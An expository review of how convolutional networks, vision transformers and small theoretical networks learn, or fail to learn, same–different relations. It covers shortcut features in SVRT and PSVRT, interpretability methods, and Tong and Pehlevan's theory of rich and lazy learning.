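# Shortcut features in neural networks trained on same–different images

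## The same–different task and what counts as a shortcut

In the same–different task, a classifier sees an image of two objects and must answer "same" if they match under a stated rule and "different" otherwise. People find this trivial, and pigeons, ducklings and bees can learn it too. Artificial neural networks often score almost perfectly on new images that resemble their training images, but many fail when the objects change in ways that don't affect whether they match. These networks have learned some rule that fits their training images, and researchers have spent more than a decade trying to identify such rules.

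Most of this work starts from the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test (SVRT), a set of 23 image-sorting problems that Fleuret, Li and colleagues (2011) published in *Comparing machines and humans on a visual categorization test*. In problem 1, a program places two irregular closed curves at random positions in a 128-by-128-pixel frame. For a "same" image, the program generates one curve and copies it to another spot. For a "different" image, it generates two curves independently. Fleuret and colleagues showed such images one at a time to 20 young adults, told them after each answer whether it was right, and left them to find the rule. Nineteen found it, after slightly more than three images on average.

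Ricci, Kim and Serre (2018), in *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*, set one of these images beside a cluttered photograph that a network had correctly labeled as a flute. Their network could not learn to sort the pairs of curves even after millions of examples. The two jobs differ in where the answer lies. A flute has a characteristic outline and keys, and a network can build detectors for them. Neither curve in problem 1 has anything comparable. Cover one curve, and the other could equally well have come from a "same" image or a "different" one. If *a* and *b* are the two objects and both categories are equally common, then

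P(same | *a*) = P(same | *b*) = 1/2,

while the pair (*a*, *b*) settles the answer completely. Ricci told a reporter for Nautilus' *Same or Different?* (2021) that the question has "nothing to do with" an image's features: two blue triangles are the same, and so are two red circles. Stabinger, Peer and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the progress of deep learning for visual relational concepts*, take their vocabulary for this from psychology. "Tree" is a perceptual concept, because a single object can fall under it by its looks. "Same" is a relational concept, and it needs at least two objects.

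### Several meanings of "same"

In SVRT problem 1, "same" means identical up to a shift in position. *MindSet*, a 2024 toolbox of psychological tests for neural networks, also uses this definition. Other SVRT problems define "same" more broadly. Two shapes count as the same in problem 19 if one is a shifted and resized copy of the other, in problem 20 if one is a mirror image of the other, and in problem 21 if one is a shifted, resized and rotated copy of the other. An upright letter L beside an L on its side is therefore a "different" image under problem 1 and a "same" image under problem 21.

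In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) generally count two objects as "same" only if they match pixel for pixel, but they acknowledge that two photographs of the same species of parrot could also count. In *A Review of Emerging Research Directions in Abstract Visual Reasoning*, Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2022) describe the task as telling apart same and different concepts, which need not share any pixels.

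What counts as a mistake depends on how "same" is defined. If it means pixel-identical, a network that checks whether two small patches have equal pixel values is correct. Tartaglini and colleagues also rendered scenes of solid objects on a table, where two copies of one object stand at different angles and are lit differently. No two objects in those scenes match pixel for pixel, so checking patches for equal values would fail.

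### The networks

A convolutional neural network (CNN) passes an image through layers of small filters. Each filter computes a weighted sum over a small patch, and the network applies it at every position. Training sets the weights. Later layers combine the outputs of earlier ones into larger and more complex features, so information from two distant objects meets only deep in the network. ResNet-50, a common CNN with 50 layers, has shortcut connections that add a block's input to its output, which makes such a deep network easier to train. (These connections have nothing to do with shortcuts in the sense of this subject.)

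A vision transformer (ViT) divides the image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide. Attention lets each patch use information from every other patch, however distant, from the first layer onward. This seems useful for comparing objects, but it does not determine which property of the objects the network will compare.

Researchers can train either kind from scratch, with random initial weights, or pretrain it on a large general collection of images. ImageNet pretraining teaches a network to assign category labels such as "barn owl" to photographs. CLIP pretraining, which used 400 million images, teaches it to match pictures with their captions. Fine-tuning then continues the training on same–different images, usually after researchers attach a new output layer with two answers. Tartaglini and colleagues used 6,400 images for this step. Pretraining helps a great deal, but it complicates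 the evidence because nobody can be quite sure which test images are new to a network trained on hundreds of millions of images.

### Shortcuts and relational representations

A shortcut is a rule that gives the right answers on images like those used in training but fails on other images where the same relation holds. The general idea comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which illustrates it with a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. At least three rules would therefore classify every training image correctly: judging by shape, counting white pixels (the moons were smaller), or going by location. The network used location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the stars and moons appeared elsewhere. Nothing in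 the training images identified shape as the intended rule, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder".

Shortcuts are different from overfitting. A network that has only memorized its training images fails on any new image, so an ordinary test on new images of the same kind reveals overfitting but not a shortcut.

Shortcuts can also arise with "same" and "different". Tartaglini and colleagues built a set of colored, textured shapes in which "same" objects match in color, texture and shape, while "different" objects differ in all three. Comparing color, texture or shape alone is then enough to classify every pair correctly. The table gives the answers Tartaglini and colleagues expect from each rule.

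| Properties that match | Compares all three | Compares color | Compares texture | Compares shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | different | different | different | different |
| Shape | different | different | different | same |
| Texture | different | different | same | different |
| Color | different | same | different | different |
| Texture and shape | different | different | same | same |
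| Color and shape | different | same | different | same |
| Color and texture | different | same | same | different |
| All three | same | same | same | same |

The training set contains only the top and bottom rows, where all four rules agree. New images of the same kind also come from those two rows, so a perfect test score doesn't show which rule a model learned. Testing on the six rows in between can distinguish the rules, and Tartaglini and colleagues found a ViT whose answers there roughly follow the color column.

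*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), a paper about robots that follow visual cues instead of their instructions, formalizes the general idea. A shortcut becomes possible when the task *T* and an irrelevant cue *Z* go together in training, so that their mutual information I(*T*; *Z*) is above zero. The paper's remedy is to test on crossed cases, where the cue and the task point to different answers. In the table, *T* corresponds to the correct answer and *Z* to whether the colors match. The only possible crossed case here is a pair of different objects that share a color, because objects that differ in color cannot be the same in all respects. A pure color matcher will therefore err only by answering "same" when the objects are different.

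Careful design does not always remove shortcuts. Fleuret and colleagues equalized the average number of black pixels between their categories and still found that many "tells" remained. In problem 8, one category has a small shape inside a larger copy of itself. Measuring how widely the black pixels spread, while ignoring the shapes, separated the two categories with an error of only 9%. Stabinger and colleagues suspect a subtler flaw in problem 1. Two independently generated curves will hardly ever resemble each other, so a network could classify most pairs using a few rough local features, such as three sharp corners on each curve, without comparing the outlines in full. Its mistakes would then be the rare "different" pairs that happen to look alike, and the errors they show from one ResNet-50 fit that description.

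Other cases are harder to classify. A Fourier transform breaks an image down into repeating patterns, and a curve with a shifted copy beside it is a repeating pattern. Stabinger and colleagues list results from a network that received the strengths of these patterns as its input. It reached 100% accuracy on problem 1 after only 20 training images, but 51%, about chance, on problem 21, where the copy may also be rotated and resized. This solution is arguably legitimate under the definition in problem 1, but it is a shortcut if the task was meant to test for "same shape".

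A shortcut is usually contrasted with a relational representation, an internal state that encodes "same" or "different" regardless of what the objects look like and that the network uses to answer. A two-level version of the task shows why such a representation is needed. Each image contains two pairs of objects, and the network must decide whether both pairs show the same relation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a natural procedure, which is to judge each pair and then check whether the two judgments agree. The last step uses only the judgments, not the objects themselves. The contrast is not strict, however, because a network that matches colors also compares two objects and might have a clean internal state for "same color". It falls short because it compares only color and ignores the objects' other features.

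### Passing, generalizing and computing

Discussions of these networks often conflate whether a network is accurate on familiar kinds of image, whether it generalizes to unfamiliar ones, and how it computes its answers. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, studied a related task in which these questions have different answers. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 to detect whether an image contained a closed outline, and it reached 99.95% accuracy on familiar kinds of image. It also handled curvy outlines and outlines with more edges than any in training, but its accuracy fell almost to chance on several sets with changed line widths or colors.

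To find out how the ResNet-50 did the task, Funke and colleagues trained a second network that had access only to patches of 33 by 33 pixels, too small to follow a whole outline. It still reached nearly 90% accuracy, largely by detecting loose ends on short line segments, so a shortcut was available. The ResNet-50 did not seem to depend on this shortcut, because it did well on images where the cue didn't work and the patch-based network failed, but the rule it did use remained unknown.

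The argument over SVRT was similar. Funke and colleagues also showed that a pretrained ResNet-50 could exceed 90% on every same–different problem in the set, where smaller CNNs had failed. By 2021, researchers disagreed about what such scores meant, Nautilus reported. Some held that a network that has grasped the relation should be able to apply it to any objects, and that CNNs could not. Funke agreed that the networks so far had not generalized, but warned against concluding that deep CNNs in general cannot learn the concept.

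Even when a model generalizes well, we can't tell from its behavior how it computes the answer, because very different algorithms can produce the same behavior. Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) give this as their reason for looking inside ViTs in *Beyond the Doors of Perception*. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) report a recent example in *Matching Object or Relation?*, using models that take both images and text. The model sees two sample pictures that share a made-up name and a pattern, such as small–large–small. It then chooses which of two further pictures deserves the name, one with the same pattern in new objects or one with the old objects in a new pattern. When the models answered directly, particular internal components drove the choice of the pattern. When they wrote out their reasoning first, they chose the pattern without depending on those components.

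### What each method can establish

A distribution-shift test changes how the test images are generated but keeps the correct rule the same, for instance by replacing outlines with filled shapes. If accuracy falls sharply, the network relied on something that the shift changed. The test seldom identifies what that was, because a new drawing style changes many properties at once, and the network may be failing to recognize the objects rather than to compare them. High accuracy on the new images rules out only the shortcuts that this shift would have broken.

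A counterfactual image edit changes one property and holds the rest fixed. For example, an edit might recolor one of two objects that differ in color, texture and shape so that their colors match. If the network's answer switches to "same", color is driving it. This test is more specific than a shift test, but it covers only the properties someone thought to edit. It also doesn't show where in the network the comparison happens.

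A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information, such as whether two items match, from a network's internal activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Lepori and colleagues could read "same" and "different" from the deep layers of a ViT with high accuracy, but altering that information there no longer reliably changed the network's answer.

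Ablation removes or silences part of a network. If performance drops, the network depended on that part, but the drop doesn't show what the part did. Almost any damage can lower performance, so careful researchers also remove random parts of the same size for comparison, as Minegishi and colleagues did. An ablation that has no effect is only weak evidence that the network didn't use the part, since other parts may do the same work.

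An interchange intervention copies part of the internal state from one image's run into another's. Suppose the first image shows a red square and a blue square, and the network answers "different". Researchers run the network on a second image that contains a red object, copy the part of the internal state they believe encodes color, and paste it over the corresponding part for the blue square. If the answer flips to "same", that part carries color and the answer depends on it. Of the five methods, this one comes closest to identifying a computation, because it tests both what a state encodes and whether the network uses it at once. Researchers must first guess the algorithm and then find the right part of the state. Lepori and colleagues used an automated search to find it, and they note that critics consider the technique too flexible when misused, because it can turn up a part that fits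 the guess but doesn't reflect how the network works.

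## Theory: rules that solve the task with and without a comparison

An interchange intervention starts from a guess about the algorithm inside a network, and theory can improve that guess. In a small enough network, one can write down weights that solve the same–different task, identify the rule they implement, and sometimes work out which weights training will favor. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (Tong and Pehlevan, 2025) does this for a network with one hidden layer. It replaces the image with two lists of random numbers, which removes the problem of finding and recognizing objects and leaves only the comparison. The paper's analysis includes a rule that compares the objects, and a footnote suggests another that doesn't.

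### Why unfamiliar objects are a problem

Older theory mostly concerned what networks cannot do. *Generalization Limits of Graph Neural Networks in Identity Effects Learning* (2023) considers a network that must sort two-letter words into doubles such as AA and non-doubles such as AB, when no training word contains Y or Z. Swapping Y and Z in the second position turns YY into YZ but leaves the training set unchanged, because neither letter occurs in it. *Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?* (2016) proves that if the swap also makes no difference to the learning algorithm, the trained network must give YY and YZ the same score, so it will get one of them wrong.

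Whether the exchange matters to the algorithm depends on how the letters are encoded. In a one-hot code, each letter has its own input, which is 1 when the letter is present and 0 otherwise. The inputs for Y and Z are always 0 in training, so nothing in training distinguishes them. *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) shows that this prevents ordinary feedforward networks trained by backpropagation from generalizing to the new letters, while distributed codes, in which letters share inputs, allow partial generalization. Pixels are closer to a distributed code, since a new shape covers many of the same pixels as old ones. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out generalization in image classifiers, but it also doesn't establish what rule they will learn.

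*When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (2023) turned the letter problem into a standard test with two templates, αα for "same" and αβ for "different". A network is trained on one alphabet of symbols and tested on another. In *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks* (2024), Tong and Pehlevan trained a plain feedforward network for this "ostensibly impossible" task on half of a set of symbols and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on the unseen half rose with the size of the set and was nearly perfect beyond about 4,000 symbols. This shows that such a network can succeed, but doesn't explain how it does so or why it needs so many symbols.

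### The network and its inputs

In the 2025 study each object is a vector of *d* random numbers, called a symbol. Every number comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/*d*, so a symbol's squared length is 1 on average. The network receives two symbols *z* and *z′* end to end, as one input *x* of 2*d* numbers. Each hidden unit *i* multiplies the input by its own weights *w*ᵢ, adds up the result, and passes it through a ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The output is

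*f*(*x*) = (1/(γ√*d*)) · Σ *a*ᵢ ReLU(*w*ᵢ · *x*),

where the readout weight *a*ᵢ sets how much unit *i* counts and in which direction. A positive output means "same" and a negative one "different". The constant γ controls how far training changes the hidden units. There are no bias terms, that is, no constants added to the weighted sums.

Before training, Tong and Pehlevan draw *L* symbols and build every training pair from them, so *L* measures how varied the training stimuli are. Half the training pairs are "same" and half are "different". Two symbols are "same" if they are identical in every number before Tong and Pehlevan add any noise. Every test pair consists of newly drawn symbols. The set-up follows *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks* (2020), which drew on research with animals, where success on new stimuli depends heavily on how varied the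 training stimuli were.

### Four units that compare

Four hidden units are enough to solve the task. Let *s* be the sum of all the numbers in *z*, and *t* the sum of all the numbers in *z′*.

1. One unit has weight +1 on every input, so it computes ReLU(*s* + *t*). A second has weight −1 everywhere and computes ReLU(−*s* − *t*). For any pair, one of the two is zero, and together they give |*s* + *t*|. Their weights are "parallel": the half that meets *z* points the same way as the half that meets *z′*.
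2. The other two units have weights of +1 on one symbol and −1 on the other. Together they give |*s* − *t*|. Their weights are "antiparallel", because the two halves point in opposite directions.
3. The parallel units get a readout weight of 1 and the antiparallel units a readout weight of −ρ, where ρ is a positive number. Leaving out the constant in front, the output is

*f* = |*s* + *t*| − ρ|*s* − *t*|.

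If the symbols are the same, then *s* = *t*. The antiparallel units cancel, the output is 2|*s*|, and the answer is "same" for any symbol, however large ρ is.

If the symbols differ, nothing cancels exactly. The numbers *s* and *t* are then independent draws from a normal distribution with variance 1, and it follows that *s* + *t* and *s* − *t* are also independent of each other, both with variance 2. With ρ = 1 the two terms are equally likely to win, and the network gets half of the "different" pairs wrong. A larger ρ tips the balance. Plot |*s* + *t*| along one axis and |*s* − *t*| along the other, and the point is equally likely to lie at any angle between 0 and 90 degrees. The network errs only if the angle is smaller than arctan(1/ρ), so

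P(correct | different) = (2/π) · arctan ρ.

This comes to about 70% at ρ = 2, 94% at ρ = 10 and 99% at ρ = 100. Raising ρ causes no errors on "same" pairs, so it has no downside in this noiseless task.

The four units compare the objects only by the sum of their numbers, so two different symbols with the same sum pass as "same" however large ρ is, just as a network that compares only color accepts two different shapes of the same color. Adding units that compare the objects along other directions fixes this. A unit can use any direction *v* in place of the all-ones pattern; with weights (*v*, −*v*), it responds to the difference between *v* · *z* and *v* · *z′*. With enough different directions, every pair of distinct symbols differs along at least one of them. Tong and Pehlevan therefore look for two general signs in trained networks. Units with positive readouts should have parallel weights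 and those with negative readouts antiparallel weights, and the negative readouts should be larger in magnitude.

### A statistic that works without comparing

A network could also do well with no antiparallel units. In their footnote, Tong and Pehlevan point out that the sum of all the inputs, *s* + *t*, has twice as much variance for "same" pairs than for "different" pairs. Adding a number to itself doubles it, which gives a variance of 4, whereas two independent numbers partly offset each other and give a variance of 2. A very large sum, positive or negative, is therefore weak evidence for "same".

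A single such sum is weak evidence of whether two symbols match, but all *d* sums together are strong evidence. The following calculation illustrates this and is not a finding about any trained network. If the symbols have dimension 64, the squared length of *z* + *z′* averages 4 for "same" pairs and 2 for "different" pairs, and with that many dimensions it is seldom far from its average. Answering "same" whenever it exceeds 2.7 is right for about 98% of "same" pairs and 97% of "different" pairs, or about 97% overall. The rule doesn't require remembering the training symbols, so it works equally well on new ones.

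Multiplying both symbols of a "different" pair by √2, which is equivalent to raising the contrast of an image, leaves them different but doubles the squared length of their sum. That squared length then has exactly the same distribution as for an ordinary "same" pair, so the length rule answers "same" about 98% of the time. In the four-unit solution, *s* + *t* and *s* − *t* both grow by a factor of √2, so the sign of the output doesn't change. The length rule is therefore a shortcut, and a test on new symbols of the usual contrast would not reveal it.

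How far it falls short of a comparison depends on the data. For any two vectors,

|*z* + *z′*|² + |*z* − *z′*|² = 2|*z*|² + 2|*z′*|².

If every symbol had the same length, the right-hand side would be fixed, and the length of the sum would determine the length of the difference. The shortcut would then be equivalent to a full comparison. It gives wrong answers only where lengths vary, and they vary little in the training data.

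The contrast test is limited here because the networks in this study are ReLU networks without bias terms. Multiplying such a network's input by √2 also multiplies its output by √2, so a change in contrast alone cannot change its answer, whatever rule it has learned. If one of these networks relies on the length of the sum, it must compare that length with something else in the input, whereas a network with bias terms could use a fixed threshold. Tong and Pehlevan left out the biases to simplify the mathematics and say that biases make little difference in practice, but they did not test how networks with biases respond to contrast.

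### Rich learning favors the comparison

In this theory, the rule a network learns depends on how much its hidden units change in training. *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* (2022) illustrates the two extremes with XOR, the smallest same–different task, in which the network must say whether two binary inputs differ. In lazy learning, the hidden weights stay very close to their random starting values, and only the readout adapts. In rich learning, all the weights change substantially, and the hidden weights come to point at the four possible inputs. If the inputs are coded as +1 and −1, those four directions are (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which is the four-unit solution for *d* = 1.

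Tong and Pehlevan use the parameter γ to control how rich learning is. Learning is rich at γ = 1 and becomes lazy as γ approaches zero, because tiny changes to the weights are then enough to change the output.

Their theorem about the rich case concerns the weights that best separate the two categories. It shows why both kinds of unit should appear. Suppose a unit squares its weighted sum instead of applying a ReLU, and call the two halves of its weights *v*₁ and *v*₂. Averaged over random symbols, its response is |*v*₁ + *v*₂|²/*d* to a "same" pair and (|*v*₁|² + |*v*₂|²)/*d* to a "different" pair. The gap between them is 2*v*₁ · *v*₂/*d*. With the total length of the weights fixed, a unit that votes for "same" makes this gap as large as possible when *v*₁ = *v*₂, and a unit that votes for "different" makes it as negative as possible when *v*₁ = −*v*₂. (A parallel unit is thus a detector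 for the sum statistic described above. The antiparallel units are what turn the network into a comparer.)

The proof assumes conditions that real training doesn't meet: squared responses, readouts fixed at +1 and −1, and unlimited training pairs and symbols. It also maximizes the average margin between the categories, whereas the usual theory of rich learning concerns the smallest margin. Finally, it identifies the best weights but doesn't show that training reaches them.

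For ReLU networks and a finite *L*, Tong and Pehlevan give a heuristic argument that simplifies training so that each pair that activates a unit moves the unit's weights one step toward or away from that pair. A unit that pushes the output toward "same" moves toward "same" pairs, each of which adds one symbol to both halves of the weights, so the halves grow alike. A unit that pushes the output toward "different" moves toward "different" pairs, which add a given symbol to only one half, usually the half where it is already stronger, while "same" pairs push both halves down. The symbol's weights in the two halves therefore become roughly opposite. In simulations of trained rich networks, the weights did become parallel and antiparallel, and the negative readouts were larger in magnitude.

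The same argument leads to a formula for accuracy on unseen symbols,

accuracy ≈ 1/2 + 1/2 · Φ(√(2(*L*² − *L*) / (13(π − 2)))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It holds for *L* of 3 or more and gives about 91% at *L* = 3, 95% at *L* = 4 and 97% at *L* = 5. With two training symbols the prediction is 75%. The dimension *d* doesn't appear. Tong and Pehlevan compared the formula with trained networks, and the two agree closely.

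The formula is not a pure prediction, because it depends on the ratio ρ of negative to positive readouts. The heuristic argument suggests a ratio of about 2, but trained networks had 1.56, and the number 13 in the formula comes from setting ρ to 1.5. With ρ = 2 the formula would give 96% at *L* = 3. A ratio of 1.5 is far too small for the four-unit network, which would then classify only 63% of "different" pairs correctly. It is enough for the trained networks because they had a thousand or more hidden units, so chance near-matches in one direction average out over the others.

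In rich learning from small initial weights, the hidden weights are approximately combinations of the training symbols. A network trained on five symbols in 512 dimensions therefore responds to any new symbol according to its overlap with those five. If the approximation held exactly, the network would classify two new symbols as "same" whenever they differed only in directions the five don't span. Random test symbols almost never differ only in those directions, so high test accuracy can't rule out this blind spot in the learned comparison.

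### Lazy learning needs many more symbols

A lazy network cannot build antiparallel units, because its hidden weights barely move, but it can still succeed by combining its random features. Tong and Pehlevan prove that for an infinitely wide network whose inputs all have length 1, the error is at most of the order of exp(−*L*/*d*²), where *L* is the number of training symbols and *d* is their dimension. To keep the error constant, *L* therefore needs to grow no faster than *d*².

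The proof describes a lazy network as a kernel predictor, which scores a new pair by its similarity to each training pair. For a new "same" pair, the squared overlap with a "same" training pair is on average twice that with a "different" one. For a new "different" pair, the two averages are equal. The predictor assigns one positive weight to all the "same" training pairs it uses and one negative weight to all the "different" ones, which lets it classify new pairs by this small imbalance. The imbalance shrinks as 1/*d*, which is why it takes many training pairs to distinguish it from noise.

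The upper bound shows that *d*² symbols are enough, but fewer might also work. It also applies to a restricted predictor chosen with the answer in mind, and a network that minimizes its training error might learn a different one. One step of the proof seems to need repair. Its example weights, 1 and −1.1, don't work beyond a handful of dimensions, because a constant term in the similarity then outweighs the imbalance. Letting the gap between the two weights shrink in proportion to 1/*d* fixes this and doesn't change the bound.

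The evidence that lazy networks are this inefficient therefore comes from simulations. With γ = 0.00001, networks often needed hundreds or thousands of symbols. Their accuracy fell as the dimension *d* grew, and the number of symbols they needed was consistent with growth as *d*². Dimension did not affect rich networks.

Tong and Pehlevan did not test which statistic their lazy networks used, and accuracy on fresh symbols can't show whether it was the sum shortcut. The theory suggests something like that shortcut, since the predictor in the proof relies on the same doubling of variance. But in the footnote they write only that such statistics "may still allow" a lazy network to learn the task.

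### Memorizing and generalizing baselines

A network that fails on new symbols might have memorized the old ones. To check for this, Tong and Pehlevan added random noise to each symbol, so that a "same" pair no longer matched exactly. They then worked out the best possible answers under two assumptions. The memorizing baseline assumes that every object is a noisy copy of one of the *L* training symbols. The generalizing baseline assumes that objects come from the full normal distribution, and its best rule depends only on the dot product of the inputs and their combined squared length.

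In dimension 64, rich networks approached the accuracy of the generalizing baseline at every noise level tested, once they had enough training symbols. Lazier networks leveled off at lower accuracy. At higher noise they still tended to beat the memorizing baseline, so they had learned something that carries over to new symbols rather than just memorizing a list of objects. It looks like a weak rule that takes many training symbols to learn.

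Matching the ideal accuracy is good evidence that rich networks use nearly all the relevant information in these inputs. The evidence applies only to the distribution they trained on, with noise added.

### From random vectors to images

Tong and Pehlevan then gave the same kind of network three image tasks. The network took the pixels as one long list and had neither the convolutional filters of a CNN nor the attention of a ViT.

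In PSVRT, each image holds two small blocks of random black-and-white pixels, and the test blocks show patterns that were absent from training. Richer networks needed fewer training patterns and continued to perform perfectly as the image grew, while lazier ones got worse. The Pentomino task uses shapes made of five joined squares, and a rotated copy counts as "same". There are only 18 shapes, and the networks were trained on some and tested on the rest. Richer networks again needed fewer training shapes, although they performed somewhat worse on larger images. In an earlier study, a similar network performed at chance on Pentomino unless it was trained in stages, but sufficiently rich networks did not need the stages.

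The weights give more direct evidence than the scores. In images with four possible locations, a unit in a rich network that pushes the answer toward "same" learned the same pattern of weights at all four. A unit that pushes the answer toward "different" learned opposite patterns at some pairs of locations, in effect subtracting one place from another, and identical patterns at other pairs. Tong and Pehlevan say it isn't obvious why those identical pairs arise. Part of the reason is that four patterns can't all be opposites of one another. A single unit therefore cancels a matching pair only in certain placements, and the network needs several such units to cover them all. The weights of lazy networks showed no visible structure.

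In the last task, which is much harder, two CIFAR-100 photographs count as "same" if they belong to the same class, and the test uses classes absent from training. The photographs first passed through VGG-19, a CNN pretrained on ImageNet, with its weights fixed. Richer networks tended to do better with few training classes, but the richest, at γ = 1, did worst of all. The weights of the next richest, at γ = 0.1, still tended toward the parallel and antiparallel pattern, though less clearly than with random vectors.

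Tong and Pehlevan suspect that the richest network overfitted to the limited set of photographs. They trained each network well past the point where it had learned the training set and reported its best test accuracy from any moment of the run. Overfitting that began late would not lower that figure, so if they are right, the overfitting must have begun before the network generalized well. Reporting the best test accuracy also inflates every score in the study to some degree.

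Richness may be too simple a scale for a case like this. In *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, Chou, Le and colleagues (2025) argue that the division into rich and lazy hides many kinds of feature learning, which depend on the training algorithm, the architecture and the data. If so, two networks could both change their features a lot and still learn different rules. A network trained on CIFAR-100 could also plausibly solve the task without a comparison, by learning features that separate the training classes well but help little with new ones.

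All three image tests change only the objects and keep the image style fixed. They support the claim that rich networks learn from fewer examples, but they are weak tests for shortcuts.

### Theory since 2025

Guan and Bradic (2026) give a more detailed account of the lazy case in *When Symbol Names Should Not Matter*. They study one-layer transformers in which only the final layer learns, and their examples include the templates αα and αβ. They split the trained classifier into an ideal part, which depends only on the template, and an error that comes from training examples that happen to share symbols. With an alphabet of ten, the chance of sharing a symbol is 10% for two random "same" pairs, 20% for a "same" and a "different" pair, and about 38% for two "different" pairs. If the ideal part separates the templates by a wide enough margin and the error stays smaller than that margin, the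 classifier gets a pair of unseen symbols right with high probability.

Their main point is that two training sets can use each symbol equally often and still lead to different generalization, because their pairs share symbols in different patterns. The 2025 bound doesn't address this, since its proof gives zero weight to any training pairs that would share a symbol. Guan and Bradic's guarantee also requires features that can already distinguish the templates on unseen symbols. A plain network with one-hot inputs doesn't meet this requirement, which agrees with the older theorems. A pair of unseen symbols has no overlap with the training pairs, so all such pairs get the same score.

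The experiments used the templates αβα and αββ, so the network had to identify which earlier symbol the last one repeats. Unmodified transformers managed this with unseen symbols but needed many examples. Adding a fixed term to the attention weights, which strengthens attention between positions that hold the same symbol, raised accuracy almost from the first few examples. The frozen features did far better once they contained a comparison, which fits the view that lazy networks struggle because they can't build one themselves. Since the features never change in this theory, it neither confirms nor contradicts the heuristic account of rich learning.

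*A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (Cheng and Lippl, 2026) applies the same kind of lazy model to a different relation, order. The networks learn from pairs such as A > B and B > C, plus one exception that breaks the ranking. On pairs outside the training set, the output is the difference between two learned ranks. On training pairs, the network adds a response specific to that pair, which can store the exception. A single network can therefore apply a rule to new pairs and use memorized responses on training pairs, and its training accuracy would not reveal this. The result doesn't carry over directly to "same" and "different", because the new pairs in the ordering task are new combinations of familiar items.

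Another limit is that Tong and Pehlevan give their network fixed random vectors, so two unseen symbols are always clearly distinct. In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) studied transformers that learn their own vectors for symbols, mostly small models on problems in propositional logic. Training tended to make the vectors of unseen symbols collapse toward one another, which hindered generalization. A network that compares vectors correctly would then label two different symbols "same" because their vectors had become nearly identical.

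## Learning-difficulty experiments: memorized positions and memorized objects

Most of this theory dates from 2025 or later. Before then, researchers tried to infer what rule a network had learned from how hard the network was to train. *Not-So-CLEVR* (Kim, Ricci and Serre, 2018) made the reasoning explicit. Whether two objects match does not depend on the size of the picture or on how many different objects could appear in it. A network that learns the relation itself should therefore learn it about as easily when either increases. A network that stores examples, or features tied to particular examples, has to store more of them, so it should learn later, reach a lower accuracy or fail. Tong and Pehlevan used the same reasoning when they checked whether the dimension of their symbols affected learning.

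### Sameness and position in SVRT

Kim and colleagues began with SVRT. For each of its 23 problems, they generated two million images, half for training, and trained nine small CNNs with two, four or six convolutional layers. About half of the problems concern position, for instance whether the largest of three shapes lies between the other two. The best network reached between 89% and 100% accuracy on these problems, according to figures that Stabinger and colleagues read off the published graph. The choice of network made little difference. The best network reached only 56% to 68% on most of the problems about sameness, and deeper networks did clearly better than shallow ones.

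The exceptions are problems 6, 16 and 17, where the best networks reached 76% to 88%. Stabinger and colleagues had earlier found that the images of exactly these three problems contain other information that reveals the category, so a network can sort them without comparing shapes. The best same–different scores in the experiment may therefore be due in large part to shortcuts.

SVRT is poorly suited to the inference Kim and colleagues wanted to make. Each problem has its own kind of picture, so a problem may be hard because of the relation it tests or because of its images. It is also hard to say how varied the randomly drawn curves are.

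### PSVRT and its control

Kim and colleagues therefore built PSVRT so that they could count the variety in the images. An item is a square of *m* by *m* pixels, each black or white at random. A program places *k* items at random on a blank field of *n* by *n* pixels, with at least one pixel between them. An image counts as "same" if at least two of its items are identical.

Every image also has a second label, "horizontal" or "vertical", which depends on the direction of the line between the items. The program picks both labels first and then makes an image to fit them, so the two tasks use the same images. If the images were simply too varied for the network, it would do poorly on both tasks.

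As a baseline, Kim and colleagues chose a CNN with four convolutional layers that easily learned both tasks with two 4×4 items in a 60×60 field. They varied one setting at a time and trained this CNN from scratch ten times per setting, on 20 million images each time. The input always measured 180×180 pixels, with smaller fields centered in a blank frame. They used no separate test set because the program kept generating new images. In the baseline setting, more than 300 billion "same" images are possible, so images almost never repeated during training, and training accuracy is in effect accuracy on new images.

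A run's learning score is the area under its learning curve, which amounts to its average accuracy over training. A run that is nearly perfect from the start scores close to 1, and one that never learns scores 0.5. Kim and colleagues averaged this score over the runs whose accuracy ever passed 55% and counted the other runs separately.

In the spatial task, accuracy began rising immediately in every run, at every setting, and soon came close to 100%. In the same–different task, accuracy typically either stayed at chance for a while and then jumped, or stayed at chance throughout training.

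| Setting varied | Range | Held fixed | Effect on the same–different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item size | 3 to 7 pixels | field of 60, two items | none visible |
| Image size | 30 to 180 pixels | items of 4, two items | lower scores; above 60, more than half of the runs never learned |
| Number of items | 2 to 6 | items of 4, field of 60 | lower scores |

Among the runs that learned, the average score fell from about 0.95 to 0.8 as the image size or the number of items increased. This average overstates the networks' performance because it excludes the runs that failed to learn. If six of ten runs stayed at 0.5 and the other four scored 0.8, the average over all ten would be 0.62. The score also depends on both learning speed and final accuracy. A run that is at chance for the first 40% of training and perfect afterward scores 0.8, and so does a run that is 80% accurate throughout. Kim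 and colleagues report that final accuracy also fell.

The effect persisted in two larger networks, one with twice as many filters and four times as many units in its later layers, and the other with twice as many convolutional layers. Both generally reached higher accuracy when they learned, but more of their runs never learned. Runs began to fail just above 60 pixels, probably in part because Kim and colleagues had picked the baseline CNN for its success at 60.

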